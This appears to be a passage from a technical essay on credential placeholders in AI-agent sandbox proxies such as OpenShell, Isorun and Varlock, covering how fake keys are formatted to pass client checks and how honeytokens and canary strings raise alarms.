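OpenClaw's *Secret Placeholder Conventions* tells documentation writers to avoid anything that resembles a real key, including the prefixes `sk-`, `xoxb-` and `AKIA`. It recommends `example-openai-key-not-real`, or `${OPENAI_API_KEY}` in examples of environment setup. Surrogates break this rule because they are designed to resemble real keys. For example, OpenShell's alias for OpenClaw's own Slack token can begin with `xoxb-`.

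The two don't really conflict, because documentation is for people and scanners, while a surrogate also has to work with a client library. But agents write documentation too, and an agent that copies its own settings into a set-up guide will turn a useful surrogate into the sort of example OpenClaw forbids. It should write the variable's name instead, which, unlike the surrogate, will also work for the reader.

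A surrogate can include a marker that shows it isn't a real key and still pass a client's format check. Isorun's *Credential Injection* shows a sandbox in which `OPENAI_API_KEY` is `sk-isorun-proxy-managed`. A client that checks for `sk-` accepts it, and a person who finds it in a log can see that it is not a key. OpenShell's `OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV` serves the same purpose. Its hyphens also help distinguish the surrogate from a real token, at least in a GitHub alias, because GitHub's tokens contain only letters, digits and underscores. `ghp_OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-GITHUB_TOKEN` therefore passes a prefix check but doesn't match a scanner's pattern for a whole token.

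If the client checks the full length and alphabet, the marker has to use permitted characters. For GitHub, a tool could produce:

`ghp_FAKEPLACEHOLDERq7Zt2LmW9xKc4RbN8sVd3`

This placeholder has the usual 40 characters. After the prefix and the 15-letter marker, 21 random characters remain. They give about 125 bits of randomness, so the marker doesn't meaningfully raise the risk of collisions or guessing. A scanner that checks only the pattern will raise an alarm, but anyone who reads the string can quickly dismiss it, and the operator can set the scanner to ignore strings with that marker. The marker must be specific to the tool, because a scanner that ignored every key containing `TEST`, for instance, could miss a real one.

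When a secret is a web address, the `.invalid` ending of Varlock's placeholder is also a marker. A script that uses this address on another machine fails when it looks up the name, so the request reaches nobody. With an ordinary made-up domain, a stranger could register the name and collect whatever the script sent. But a client that tries to connect to the placeholder inside the sandbox will presumably fail too, because Varlock's rules match the real host.

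### A stray placeholder as an alarm

A placeholder in the wrong place can be the first sign of an attack. OpenShell's security findings and Varlock's `skipped-placeholder` entries can alert an operator to it, but the proxy generates both. If an attacker steals the placeholder and tries it at GitHub from another machine, GitHub rejects the unknown token and the operator is not alerted.

Elsewhere, security teams already use fake credentials, called honeytokens or canaries, that do raise an alarm. GitGuardian's *Protect endpoints with Honeytokens* describes a decoy that a company puts on each developer's machine, either an Amazon login or a configuration for the server-management system Kubernetes. The decoy gives access to nothing, so nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. When someone does, the alert includes their network address, the time, and the machine that held the decoy, according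 to GitGuardian's *Catch credential stealers on your endpoint fleet* (2026).

An Amazon decoy can do this because it is a real key. Obormot's *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes a canary service in which each decoy belongs to an Amazon user account whose activity log the service watches. Zeltser's *Plant honeytokens* puts the alarm's delay at 2 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for an automated attack to try everything else it has stolen.

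A proxy can react sooner, before the request leaves. The security proxy grith gives each request a risk score and denies any that reaches 8.0. According to grith's *Canary detection*, a planted string adds 9.5, enough to have the request denied whatever the rest of the score is. grith recommends planting the string somewhere the agent has no legitimate reason to read.

Given that advice, a placeholder makes a poorer alarm than a decoy, because the agent is supposed to read its placeholders and will sometimes quote them. If grith treated placeholders as canaries, it would block every later call to the model after a single quotation appeared in the transcript. A placeholder sent to an unapproved host is a much stronger signal than a quoted one, though a badly written script can also send one there.

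An operator could combine the two by using a decoy Amazon key as the surrogate for a real one, though none of the products described here documents doing this. The proxy would re-sign normal requests with the real key, as OpenShell and Varlock already do. If a thief used the decoy elsewhere, Amazon would log it and the operator would get an alert. An honest client that bypassed the proxy would also trigger the alert, but the operator would want to know about that too. The method only works with services that can issue a key with no permissions and let the operator monitor its use.
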